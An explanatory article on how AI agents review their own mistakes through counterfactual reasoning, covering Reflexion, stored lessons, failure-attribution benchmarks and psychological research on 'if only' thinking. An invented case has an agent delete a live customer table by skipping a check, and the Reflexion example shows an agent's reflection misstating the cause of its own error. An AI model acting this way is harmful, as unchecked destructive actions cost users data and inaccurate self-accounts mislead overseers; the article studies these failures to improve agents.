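# How AI agents should reason about what they could have done differently after a mistake

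## The terms, and how AI agents review their own failures

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind chatbots. An AI agent is an LLM that works on a task by choosing actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reading each result before choosing the next. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Because agents act, their errors have effects outside the conversation. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that once a model can modify files or run code, a false statement can become a concrete failure.

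After a failure, an agent can do a self-review, in which it goes back over the record of what it did and works out what it could have done differently. It can then use the answer in later tasks. Researchers have built many systems that do this, and since 2026 at least one large AI company has sold it as a product feature. Psychologists have studied a similar habit in people, called counterfactual thinking, since the 1980s.

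### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a thought or claim about what would have happened if something in the past had been different, such as "If I had left earlier, I would have caught the train." Psychologists call a counterfactual upward if the imagined outcome is better than the real one ("if only I had checked") and downward if it is worse ("at least there was a backup"). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of a downward counterfactual in which someone walks away from a car accident, thinks that at least they escaped serious injury, and feels better. According to the functional theory of counterfactual thinking, upward counterfactuals help people do better next time.

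Counterfactuals are useful for reviewing a failure because they are closely tied to causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of Suzy, who throws a rock at a window while Billy ties his shoes. The window would have stayed whole if Suzy had not thrown the rock, but it would have shattered even if Billy had left his shoes untied. So the throw caused the damage and the shoe-tying did not. The same test applies to a failed task, where a step mattered if a different step would have changed the result. Philosophers agree that this test needs refinement, but it is a reasonable first tool.

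Every counterfactual also depends on background facts that the speaker leaves unstated. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a dry match in an ordinary room, but it is false if the room had no oxygen. An agent that writes "if I had done X, the task would have succeeded" also relies on unstated assumptions, and some of them may be wrong.

### What an agent sees and what it keeps

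A language model responds to the text it is currently given, which developers call its context. An agent's context contains its instructions, descriptions of its tools and the results of its actions so far. Space is limited, and Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows longer, so developers cannot rely on pasting in every past attempt.

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions and observations in one attempt. It can run to hundreds of steps, but it includes only what the agent did and saw, usually a small part of what was going on. Memory is a store outside the model that keeps past trajectories, or notes about them, and returns some of them to the context when they seem relevant.

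A lesson is a short text that an agent writes in a self-review and receives again in later tasks. In the usual method, described in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a language model reads the failed trajectory, identifies a cause, such as a date in the wrong format, and writes a lesson about it. The system stores the lesson in memory and places it at the start of the context when a new task resembles the old one closely enough. Some developers also prescribe a format for lessons. Mitra and Saluja (2026), in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, used the form "WHEN situation THEN action", so the writer has to state when the advice applies.

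### The Reflexion loop

Much of this work goes back to a method that Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reflexion*. It gives language models three roles. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model writes about what went wrong. The loop has five steps:

1. **Act.** The Actor works on the task and produces a trajectory.
2. **Receive a result.** The Evaluator returns a score, often just pass or fail. For factual questions, the researchers compared the answer with the correct one. For programming, the agent wrote its own tests and ran them. For simulated household tasks, one version used a simple rule: the attempt counted as failing if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it took more than 30 actions.
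3. **Write a reflection.** The Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and explains the failure in words.
4. **Store it.** The reflection goes into memory, which usually holds only the latest one to three.
5. **Try again.** The environment returns to its starting state, and the Actor attempts the same task with the reflections in its context.

Step 3 introduces the counterfactual. Suppose that action *a*ᵢ led the agent into wrong actions *a*ᵢ₊₁ and *a*ᵢ₊₂. The reflection should then state that a different action, *a*ᵢ′, would have led to better ones, so that the Actor chooses *a*ᵢ′ next time. To do this, the model has to identify which of many actions was responsible for a single final score, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. The loop stores the model's answer without testing it, so only the retry can show whether the answer was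 any good.

An example that Shinn and colleagues print in full shows why the retry is a weak test. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a simulated bedroom. The agent picked up a mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp on it. It then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, wrote that it had found one, and tried twice to switch it on. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

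But on that second attempt the agent again took the mug first and turned to the lamp second, the same order it had blamed in its reflection. The note about where the lamp stood seems to have helped instead. The reflection leaves out the actual error, which was "finding" a lamp on a desk without one. An agent can succeed after a reflection even if it has misidentified the cause of its failure.

Such errors happen partly because the model that failed is also the reviewer. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why self-critique rarely contradicts a tool result that looks well formed but is wrong. A model that accepted the result once is likely to accept it again on review.

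The quality of the result in step 2 also matters. Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-4, a leading model at the time, on 50 hard Rust programming problems, removing parts of the loop in turn. It solved 60% of them without the loop and 68% with the full loop. With tests but no written reflection, it still solved 60%. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 52%, because the agent could not tell whether its program already worked and made harmful edits. On these problems, reflection helped only when the agent had some evidence about whether it had failed.

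Tests can also be wrong. On one set of Python problems, about 16% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were incorrect, so the loop stopped early with no failure to reflect on. In a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not helpful.

These scores are now of historical interest. Recent results are mixed. Mitra and Saluja found that notes written from an agent's failures beat notes written without them by 4.0 percentage points on isolated decisions, but they did not demonstrate a gain in full conversations. The main finding of *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) is that agents can fix their failures but have trouble applying what they learned to other cases.

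Reflexion also had the advantage that the agent could retry the same task in a reset environment, which most real work doesn't allow. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't start over, so its review has to help with different tasks later. Commercial systems are designed for this use. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a feature named "dreaming", a scheduled process that reads an agent's past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and revises the agent's memory. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or inspect them first. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, one run can read up to 100 sessions, and it builds a new memory without changing the old one.

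### Changing the context and changing the weights

A lesson changes the model's context but not its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any given context. In the usual notation, π_θ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action *a* in situation *s*. Adding a lesson *L* to the context changes this probability to π_θ(*a* | *s*, *L*), but θ stays the same, so the old behavior returns if the lesson is removed. Training replaces θ with new weights θ′, so the change persists whatever the context contains.

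The two approaches can start from the same failure. Dong and colleagues take a failed trajectory and find the first wrong turn. They restore the environment to its state just before that turn, add a written hint to the context, and let the model continue. If the model completes the task, they delete the hint and train the model on the successful continuation, which teaches it to recover without the hint. A system that relied on context would instead keep the hint and show it to the model again.

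People can read, correct or delete a written lesson much more easily than a change in weights. But a lesson takes up space in the context, and it helps only if the system retrieves it at the right moment and the model follows it. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It trains a model on stored experience, then compares the trained model working without those records to the original model working with them. It removes records from the searchable memory only for skills on which the trained model does well enough in this comparison. Mitra and Saluja note that model developers mostly use agents' failures for training. Self-review in the sense of Reflexion works through the context, so it produces text that people can examine.

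### An example: the wrong database

An invented case shows how these terms apply. A company asks an agent to change the structure of a table in its test database, where engineers try things out. The company also has a live database, which its customers use and which contains a table of the same name. The agent's trajectory has seven steps:

1. It reads the request.
2. It lists the files in the project.
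3. It reads a settings file, which names two databases, one test and one live.
4. It writes a command that will delete the old table and build a new one.
5. It connects to the database without checking which of the two is active.
6. It looks for the table by name and finds it, as it would have in either database.
7. It runs the command. The live database is the active one, and the customers' table is gone.

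The latest backup is six hours old, so the company can restore the table but will lose whatever customers have entered since then. The agent's account also had permission to delete tables in the live database, which the task did not require.

"The mistake" in this story could mean several things. One is the bad outcome, the loss of six hours of data. Another is a bad decision, meaning a choice that was poor given what the agent knew when it made it. On the standard view in decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a rational action is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probability. The actual result doesn't affect whether the action was rational. By step 5 the agent had read that there were two databases, and one quick command would have shown which was active. Skipping that check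 would have been a bad decision even if the test database had been the active one. A third is the broken instruction. The request concerned the test database and the agent altered the live one, although it never chose to depart from the request.

In this case all three occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. Small changes to the story separate them:

| What happens | Bad outcome | Bad decision | Broken instruction |
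|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent skips the check, but the test database is active | No | Yes | No |
| The agent checks and uses the test database, but a disk fails and the test table is lost | Yes | No | No |
| The user also asked to approve any deletion; the agent checks, then deletes the test table without asking | No | Arguably | Yes |

An agent that reviews only the attempts that ended badly will miss the second row, where it made the same poor choice but the attempt ended well. It may also draw a needless lesson from the third row.

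In the original case, the reviewing agent has to decide which step to change and what else to assume. It could have noted at step 3 that there were two databases and resolved to find out which was active, checked at step 5, or stopped for confirmation at step 7. Any of these might have saved the table, but only given certain background facts. For example, the claim "If I had checked, the table would have survived" depends on the check returning the right answer and the agent acting on it.

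The agent could have run the check, but it did not set the backup schedule or grant itself the permissions. It is less clear whether it should have noticed that its permissions were too broad and told someone.

The agent also has to decide what lesson to store. "Check which database is active before deleting a table" would apply to many later tasks. "The settings file in this project names two databases" would help only in this project, and "never delete tables" would prevent the accident but also block a lot of legitimate work. The agent then has to decide how cautious to be next time, when the request is routine, the database really is the test one, and the user is waiting.

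## The functional theory of counterfactual thinking and the evidence from people

After a mistake, people also have to work out what to change and how careful to be next time, and they often do this by thinking "if only". Roese and Morrison (2009), in *The Psychology of Counterfactual Thinking*, recall that research in the 1980s and 1990s emphasized the negative effects of these thoughts, such as regret and biased decisions. By contrast, the central claim of the functional theory of counterfactual thinking is that people imagine a better past largely to do better in the future.

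The psychologist Neal Roese published early experimental tests of the idea in 1994. He and Kai Epstude developed a fuller version in 2008 and revised it in *The functional theory of counterfactual thinking* (2017) to deal with evidence against it.

### From the thought to the action

According to the theory, the process starts when someone falls short of a goal. Epstude and Roese (2008) argue that most "if only" thoughts in daily life are about reaching goals. A student who fails an exam feels bad. The feeling signals that something needs fixing, and the student starts to think about what would have led to a pass. That thought can change later behavior in two ways.

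The content-specific pathway uses the information in the counterfactual thought. Smallman (2010), in *The Role of Relevant Information in Functional Counterfactual Thinking*, divides it into three steps. A student's failure on an exam prompts a counterfactual ("I should have read the textbook"), the counterfactual prompts an intention ("I will read the textbook next time"), and the intention leads the student to read it before the next exam. Once the student has solved the problem, the counterfactual thoughts subside.

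This pathway works only as well as the person understands the cause. According to Roese and Morrison, psychologists generally assume that a counterfactual makes a causal belief more vivid when the person already finds it plausible, but doesn't create the belief. A student who wrongly blames a noisy room will have a vivid "if only" thought about noise and form an intention that doesn't help.

The content-neutral pathway does not depend on what the thought is about. It can work through motivation, because comparing the result with a better one makes the failure feel worse, and the person tries harder, perhaps at something unrelated. It can also work through what psychologists call a mindset, in which someone who has just been thinking about alternatives keeps looking for them in the next task. Smallman cites experiments with a classic puzzle in which people have to fix a candle to a wall using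 a box of tacks. People in a counterfactual mindset were more likely to find the solution, which is to empty the box and use it as a shelf.

*Examining the Preparatory Function of Counterfactual Thinking* (Bogani, 2023) shows how the two pathways' predictions differ. Suppose you arrive late at a show and think "if only we had left earlier". If the content-specific pathway is at work, you would leave earlier for the next show, but the thought would have little effect on when you leave to catch a plane. If the content-neutral pathway is at work, you might also leave earlier for a job interview, or do something else that helps, such as looking up the least congested route.

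The theory also includes a condition that its supporters call opportunity, which means that the person believes the situation can be changed and that a chance to change it will come. Without opportunity, imagining a better past only brings regret. Van Hoeck, Watson and Barbey (2015), in their review *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, conclude that upward counterfactuals do no good in such cases, and they cite links between these thoughts and distress in people recently diagnosed with cancer.

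### Upward thoughts for preparation, downward thoughts for comfort

Early versions of the theory held that upward counterfactuals have a preparative function, because they point to something the person could do differently. They held that downward counterfactuals have an affective function, meaning they make people feel better.

The comfort comes from the contrast between what happened and what might have happened. Winning $50 is pleasant, but less so for someone who nearly won $100. Roese and Morrison describe a study in which Olympic silver medalists were less satisfied than bronze medalists. The silver medalists tended to think about the gold they had almost won, while the bronze medalists thought about how they might have won no medal.

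Later findings weakened this pairing. De Brigard (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Counterfactual Thinking*, notes that some upward counterfactuals bring no regret and some downward ones bring no relief. Keith Markman and Matthew McMullen proposed that the effect also depends on whether a person compares the imagined alternative with what really happened (evaluation) or dwells on it as if it were real (reflection). The table uses their examples of a student who got a B and a driver who pulled out without checking the mirrors as a truck came past.

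| | Evaluation | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Upward** | "I got a B when I could have had an A." Feels worse, and tends to motivate. | "Imagine if I had got that A." Feels better, and can use up the motivation. |
| **Downward** | "Lucky that the truck missed me." Feels better, and can make the driver complacent. | "That truck nearly hit me." Feels worse, and tends to motivate. |

Markman, McMullen and colleagues (2006) tested part of this scheme in *Counterfactual thinking and regulatory fit*. Students solved anagrams, imagined a better or worse result, and then either reflected on it or compared it with their actual result. Before the students solved a new set of anagrams, the researchers described the same payment in one of two ways. Some students started from $4 and could gain a dollar, while others started from $5 and could lose one. The analysis covered 152 students.

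When students stood to gain, upward thoughts increased their persistence more than downward thoughts did. When they stood to lose, upward evaluation increased persistence more than upward reflection, and downward reflection increased it more than downward evaluation. So a thought about a worse outcome can also prepare people, if they take it as a warning. In a related anagram experiment, Markman, McMullen and Elizaga (2008) reported in *Counterfactual thinking, persistence, and performance* that evaluating an upward counterfactual improved both persistence and performance more than reflecting on one did.

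### Experiments that support the theory

In an early study, *The Mental Simulation of Better and Worse Possible Worlds*, Markman, Gavanski and colleagues (1993) had people play blackjack against a simulated opponent. Everyone gained $5, but some players expected to play three more hands and others expected none. Those who expected to play again produced more upward counterfactuals, which are thoughts about how things could have gone better. This fits the idea that people look for improvements when they can use them, but it does not show that the thoughts improved anyone's play.

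In his 1994 experiments, Roese took up that question by telling people which kind of thought to have. In one, students recalled a disappointing exam and then imagined either a better or a worse result. Those who imagined a better one formed stronger intentions to do things that would help them succeed. In another, people worked on anagrams at a computer, and upward counterfactuals led to more improvement than downward ones. Additive counterfactuals, in which a person imagines doing something extra ("if only I had read the textbook"), also led to more improvement than subtractive ones, in which the person imagines leaving something out ("if only I hadn't gone out"). The effects on mood in the anagram experiment were not significant, although downward thoughts had made people feel better earlier in the series.

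Smallman and Roese then tested whether counterfactual thoughts prompt intentions. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* (Huang, Xie and Chen, 2021) describes the design. Participants read about a small mishap, such as milk spilled on the floor. In some trials they then read a counterfactual ("I could have been more careful"), and in others they judged how often such mishaps happened to them. They then answered yes or no to an intention, such as "In the future I will be more careful." They answered faster after the counterfactual than after the frequency judgment, which suggests that the counterfactual had already brought the intention to mind.

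Smallman's dissertation has some evidence against the possibility that answers were faster only because "more careful" appears in both sentences. In the last of its five experiments, a counterfactual about one specific action also facilitated an intention to take a different action relevant to the same problem. In her other experiments, counterfactuals about specific behaviors facilitated intentions better than counterfactuals about character traits, and the intentions they facilitated were specific ones. *Learning from yesterday's mistakes to fix tomorrow's problems* (Smallman and McCulloch, 2012) found that timing matters too, with the effect on intentions appearing for recent events and actions in the near future.

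People do not always act on their intentions. To connect intention to action, Huang and colleagues use a separate meta-analysis of 47 experiments, in which people who had formed an intention were more likely to act on it. Those experiments did not involve counterfactuals, so they support the step from intention to action but do not test the whole sequence from counterfactual thought to intention to action. Smallman cites one study that comes closer. Among students who had received an exam grade, counterfactual thoughts were associated with improvement on the next exam, and the students' belief that the imagined action would cause success accounted for the association.

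Hammell and Chan (2016) measured performance directly in *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking*. A prefactual is a thought about how things will go if something is different, such as "my score will be better next time if I aim higher". They had 42 students play three rounds of archery on a Nintendo Wii, with two-and-a-half-minute breaks between rounds. During the breaks, 14 students wrote counterfactuals about their score, 14 wrote prefactuals, and 14 completed drawings unrelated to archery.

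Both groups that thought about the game improved from each round to the next. The drawing group improved between the first and second rounds, but its score in the third round was not significantly better than in the first. Hammell and Chan had expected prefactuals to help more, because people writing them concentrate on things they can control, but they found no significant difference between the two kinds of thought. The results were the same when 42 other people tried to balance on a wobble board.

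With 14 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a modest difference between counterfactuals and prefactuals. The comparison task, drawing, kept people from thinking about the game at all, so the improvement might have come from any kind of thinking about it.

### Do people's own counterfactuals prepare them?

In most of these experiments, researchers told participants to imagine a better outcome. Mercier, Rolison and colleagues (2017), in *Questioning the preparatory function of counterfactual thinking*, asked whether the counterfactuals people produce unprompted are useful. People who have just failed at a task tend to imagine changing things they could not have controlled, such as how hard the problems were. When they think about their next attempt, they focus far more on what they can do. If the main purpose of counterfactuals were to prepare people for future attempts,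 the two kinds of thought should be much more alike.

Supporters of the theory have responded by faulting the tasks. Experimenters had chosen the activity, so participants had few decisions of their own to reconsider, and puzzles such as mental arithmetic under time pressure offer few strategies to change. On this view, people would produce more useful counterfactuals in richer tasks they had chosen themselves.

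Experiments have so far given these replies little support. Bogani reports a 2022 experiment in which the extent to which participants had initiated the task made no difference to what their counterfactuals were about. He also designed a shooting game with moving targets, obstacles and wind to give players plenty of strategies to reconsider. In his first experiment with the game, 58% of the 300 players still completed the sentence "My score would have been higher if only..." with something beyond their control. A later experiment, with about 500 players, tested whether counterfactuals improved a second performance. Most of the results from the three experiments did not fit the theory's predictions.

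Bogani also found that people readily look up what they would have got from an option they turned down, even when the information can't help them in later choices. Some of this interest may be plain curiosity.

This evidence counts mainly against the theory's account of why people have counterfactual thoughts. The thoughts could still help, and someone who designs a review procedure can ask for a particular kind. Mercier and colleagues also found that people produced more counterfactuals about things they could control when explicitly instructed to do so.

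### When "if only" gets in the way of learning

A more serious objection is that counterfactuals can make people do worse. *If only I could stop generating counterfactual thoughts* (Petrocelli, Seta and colleagues, 2012) tested this by giving 41 students a practice exam with four questions each in English, math, reading and science. The students saw the correct answers with explanations, typed the first thought that came to mind after each one, studied for at least five minutes and took a final exam. One student wrote "Shoulda read the question more carefully." About 95% of the counterfactuals were upward.

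Students improved only in the subjects where they had not written a counterfactual. They spent an average of 38 extra seconds studying the subjects where they had written one, and 117 extra seconds studying the others.

That difference in study time is weaker evidence than it looks. The two figures are totals that together make up all the extra time the students spent. The average student wrote only 1.41 counterfactuals across the four subjects, so most students probably had more subjects without a counterfactual than with one. They would have spent more total time on the subjects without one even if they had studied every subject equally. As Petrocelli and colleagues acknowledge, the students may also have written counterfactuals about subjects they were bad at or disliked.

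Their follow-up avoids both problems by randomly assigning 57 students to two groups. After each wrong answer, one group had to write how they might have got it right, and the other wrote whatever came to mind. The counterfactual group studied for 136 seconds beyond the minimum, compared with 183 for the free-writing group. Only the free-writing group improved significantly, and it scored 0.92 standard deviations higher on the final exam, although the groups had started level.

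Petrocelli and colleagues think the counterfactuals gave students a false sense of competence. A student who thinks "I would have got that right if I had read it properly" has explained the error away and sees less need to study. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than the exam result, because the groups did not differ in how they rated their skill in any of the four subjects. The researchers found the expected link only after combining those ratings into one score.

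Two differences in design may explain why these results differ from those of Hammell and Chan. First, the comparison group in the exam study was still thinking about its answers, and some of those students wrote counterfactuals without being asked, while the archers' comparison group drew pictures. Second, the exam students could decide how long to study, so overconfidence could lead them to practice less, while every archer played the same number of rounds. Counterfactuals may help compared with not thinking about a failure, but may do harm when they replace further work.

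Roese and Epstude responded to evidence that counterfactual thinking can do harm by stating more clearly when it should help. According to Huang and colleagues, the 2017 revision of the theory requires that the person draw an accurate conclusion about the cause and be able to use it in practice. A trainee pilot meets both requirements by thinking "I would have landed better if I had remembered to lower my flaps", but not by wishing that the rock music had been louder.

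This amendment is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a supporter can always say that a counterfactual that failed to help must have been inaccurate or unusable. A fair test would have to establish how accurate the thought was before looking at later performance. The exam studies did not do this. Some of the students may have been right that more careful reading would have saved them, and others may not have known the material.

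Even an accurate counterfactual may not help people improve. In work published in 2008, the psychologist Sean McCrea studied self-handicapping, in which people put obstacles in their own way, for example by not preparing for a test. A student who fails may then think, "I would have done well if I had studied." This may be true, and the cause is easy to change, but the student uses it as an excuse. McCrea found that such thoughts protected people's self-esteem and reduced their motivation to improve.

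The theory can partly account for this, since its supporters accept that counterfactuals also regulate mood. Huang and colleagues describe a list of conditions from other researchers that covers McCrea's case better. To be useful, a counterfactual must identify the cause accurately, concern something the person controls, lead to a specific intention or a marked rise in motivation, and describe something the person can do later. The excuse doesn't meet these conditions because no intention follows from it.

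Gambling raises a different problem, because on a slot machine there is almost nothing to learn. *For Better and For Worse* (Anthony, Cowley and Blaszczynski, 2023) reports a study of 138 people recruited at clubs with gaming machines, half of them frequent gamblers. Each person played 300 games on a simulated machine with wins and losses fixed in advance, then rated how much better and how much worse the result could have been. Infrequent gamblers showed the usual pattern of thinking mostly about a better result after losing and a worse one after winning. Frequent gamblers tended to think about both, whether they had won or lost.

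Anthony and colleagues argue that this double pattern helps frequent gamblers justify continuing to gamble. After a loss, the upward thought suggests a way to win next time, and the downward thought eases the disappointment that might have made them stop. The ratings show that the pattern exists, but not that it causes people to gamble more. By Roese and Epstude's requirements, an upward counterfactual about how to play a slot machine shouldn't help, because it gets the cause of the loss wrong, though to the gambler it may feel just like a lesson.

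### Reviews held by teams

Outside the laboratory, aircrews, hospital teams and military units hold debriefs, also called after-action reviews, in which they discuss what they intended, what happened and what they should change. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli, 2013) combined the results of many studies and found that, on average, both teams and individuals performed better when they held debriefs.

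This is encouraging for reviews in general, but it is weaker evidence about counterfactuals in particular, because a debrief also brings together what several people saw, and often recordings or an outside observer's notes. Any of these can correct a mistaken belief about the cause. A student alone with a wrong answer and a ready excuse has none of this help, and neither does an agent that reviews its work using only its own record.

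### What could apply to a system without feelings

The content-specific pathway doesn't require feelings, which AI systems may or may not have. In people, feeling bad signals that something went wrong, but a failed test or an instruction to review the attempt can start the process just as well. The remaining steps pass on information about what to do. In Roese's anagram experiment, performance improved without a significant change in mood. That result is consistent with a pathway that doesn't need feelings, but it is weak evidence that mood played no part.

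More recent work on human learning also describes counterfactual thinking in terms of information. *Good and consequential counterfactual outcomes are prioritized during learning* (Nussenbaum and Daw, 2025) starts from the problem that people could have done far more things than they have time to imagine. In its first results, 69 participants gave the most weight to alternatives with large outcomes and to those better than what they had chosen. An AI agent could use the same rule to decide which alternatives to consider.

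The step from thought to intention needs more care in an agent. A person who resolves to read the textbook may remember to do so when the next exam approaches, but an agent depends on its memory system to retrieve the lesson at the right time. Bogani links the content-specific pathway to implementation intentions, which tie an action to a particular cue. Mitra and Saluja's "WHEN situation THEN action" format for agents' lessons has the same structure.

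Only part of the content-neutral pathway may carry over to language models. The mindset version may not need feelings, because in people the effect has appeared after both upward and downward thoughts. Text about alternatives could plausibly lead a model to consider more alternatives in its next task, and researchers could test this directly. The motivational version depends on feeling worse and then trying harder, so there is little reason to assume that it carries over. A model might work longer after reading a regretful note, but this would not show that it felt anything, because it learned from human writing, in which regret and renewed effort often appear together.

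Downward counterfactuals provide information as well as comfort, though comfort is the part of the theory with the least obvious use for an agent. In the case of the deleted customer table, the company would have lost everything if there had been no backup. That thought may relieve a person, and it gives an agent a reason to confirm that a recent backup exists before deleting anything.

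## Finding the decision that went wrong

Before an agent can imagine a better choice, it has to work out which choice to replace. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into three steps. Detection is noticing that something failed. Localization is finding where in the trajectory the mistake happened. Diagnosis is saying what kind of mistake it was and what caused it.

In the invented case of the deleted customer table, the agent's own record shows no failure because every command ran as written, including the deletion at step 7. The agent may learn of the problem only when someone complains. The earliest faulty decision was at step 5, where the agent didn't check the connection, although step 7 is the more obvious place to look because the table disappeared there. The agent assumed the test database was active, and finding a table with the right name at step 6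 seemed to confirm this.

An agent that stops its review at step 7 is likely to blame the deletion command. That command would have been fine in the test database, so a lesson about how to write such commands would not correct the real mistake.

### Why the visible error comes late

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured how long such mistakes stay hidden. They studied 1,184 failed attempts at command-line tasks by agents that used seven different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people checked every failed attempt. The median attempt ran for 27 steps, but the error that determined the failure came at a median of step 7. By about step 12, half of the attempts had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble typically came at about step 16.

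One of their cases resembles the database example. At step 2, an agent tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project's version history. A reviewer who started from that message might well blame the save command.

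In 58% of the failures, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common single cause, at 31%, was a false premise, meaning the agent acted on an assumption it hadn't verified, as the database agent did.

A wrong diagnosis also wastes steps while the agent is still working. In 24% of the failed attempts, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. These attempts accounted for 39% of the steps that agents wasted after they could no longer recover.

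### How well two models reviewed recorded failures

Huang and colleagues tested the three steps separately. They collected 1,821 recorded attempts at six tasks: text adventure games, simulated household chores, grid navigation, science experiments, web shopping and group travel planning. Two language models annotated the failures, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the important ones. The researchers then questioned two other models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, both now well behind the best models.

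When asked whether the agent's performance had room for improvement, GPT-4.1 answered correctly about 94% of the time and Qwen3-32B about 95%, but the test made this easy. The prompt showed the final score next to the maximum, and an agent doing ordinary work often has no score to look at. Every attempt in the collection also contained a failure, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. In travel planning, where the mistakes were subtler, accuracy was only 66% for GPT-4.1 and 60% for Qwen3-32B.

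To locate the failure, the models had to name up to three ranges of steps. The researchers scored each range by its overlap with the correct one, which is the number of steps the two ranges share divided by the total number of steps they cover together. If the failure covers steps 5 to 7 and the model answers 5 to 6, the overlap is 2/3. The average overlap was 0.57 for GPT-4.1 and 0.46 for Qwen3-32B.

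For diagnosis, the researchers told the models which steps to look at, but GPT-4.1 still chose the right type of failure only 56% of the time and Qwen3-32B only 45%.

To pass, a model had to detect the failure, reach an overlap of at least 0.6, and then identify the underlying mistake. Both models passed in fewer than 30% of attempts. They failed most often at diagnosing the mistake.

### Whether a correct diagnosis prevents a repeat

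Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents could avoid a failure they had seen before. An agent first receives a recorded attempt that contains a certain type of failure, in some tests followed by unrelated attempts. It then takes over another recorded attempt just before the same type of failure occurred, and continues from there. The failure avoidance rate (FAR) is the share of tests in which the agent avoids that failure:

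FAR = tests in which the agent avoids the target failure ÷ all tests

A program decides whether the agent has avoided the failure. For a single wrong action, it counts the failure as avoided if none of the agent's later steps produces an observation from the original mistake. For longer patterns, such as walking in circles, it compares sequences of observations. In 132 cases where a person and a language model had reached the same judgement, the program matched that judgement 82% of the time. An agent can avoid a failure without succeeding, so one that wanders off and achieves nothing can still have a high FAR.

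Most methods that learn from past attempts helped agents avoid the failure somewhat more often. In the text adventures with Qwen3-32B, an agent with no memory of earlier attempts avoided it 30.1% of the time. Reflexion, the 2023 method of written self-review, reached 31.9%, and the best method reached 43.1%.

The researchers then compared these results with how well the model had reviewed the earlier failure. For mistakes in a single action, the pattern was as follows:

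| The model's review of the earlier failure | Failure avoided later |
|---|---|
| Detection, location and diagnosis all correct | 48.5% |
| Detection and location correct, diagnosis wrong | about 21% |
| Detection or location wrong | 39.6% |

The middle figure is calculated from the published group sizes and rates. The model detected and located the failure in 745 cases, and agents avoided the failure in 34.6% of them. In 363 of those cases the model also diagnosed the failure correctly, and agents avoided it in 48.5% of them. In the other 382, they avoided it about 21% of the time.

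So finding the right step did not help unless the model also understood what was wrong there. Huang and colleagues suggest that a correct location with a wrong diagnosis gives the agent nothing useful to do and may mislead it. In the database example, such a review might point to step 5 but say the agent should have used a different password. These figures are correlations, though, and failures that are easy to explain may also be easy to avoid.

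The researchers also report that agents forget. With the EvoTest method, FAR in the text adventures fell from 48.1% to 16.7% when the number of earlier attempts rose from one to ten. But FAR also fell, from 23.3% to 8.3%, for the agent without memory, which had nothing to forget. The percentages for ten attempts also appear to come from only about a dozen tests each, so some of the decline may reflect harder tests or chance. With ReMem, a method that selects and consolidates what it stores, FAR barely declined, from 37.0% to 36.4%.

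Lessons also transferred poorly between games. When the agent had seen only one failed attempt, and it came from a different game, the agent scored lower on average with every memory method than without memory. This can happen when a reflection records details that help only in the original game. One reflection on a detective game recorded its layout, including which way to leave the chief's office and which restaurant to avoid. A more general reflection on the same game was to examine any object that a character hands over.

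### Finding the exact step

Other researchers focus on localization, which they usually call failure attribution. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used test set of 184 failed attempts, mostly by teams of agents that divide a task among themselves. The goal is to find the decisive error in each attempt, defined counterfactually as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

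The best method in 2025 found the exact step at fault only 14.2% of the time, but newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the records to five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and simply asked which step was at fault.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate method. It maps which steps used information from earlier ones, marks suspicious steps, traces each of these back to its source and forward to its effects, and then asks a model to choose the decisive error. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the team gave the wrong total at step 19. The table was correct, but the comparison left out one of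 its films, so the decisive error was at step 16.

For the deleted table, the same tracing leads from the deletion at step 7 back to the connection at step 5.

Deng and colleagues also tested their method on data from *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which contains 12,326 failed attempts. Each was made by replaying the start of a successful attempt and then inserting an error.

| Test | Average or range of length | Exact step found |
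|---|---|---|
| Who&When, shorter records, plain question (Zheng and colleagues) | 9 steps on average | 43–52% |
| Who&When, longer records, plain question (Zheng and colleagues) | 29 steps on average | 25–39% |
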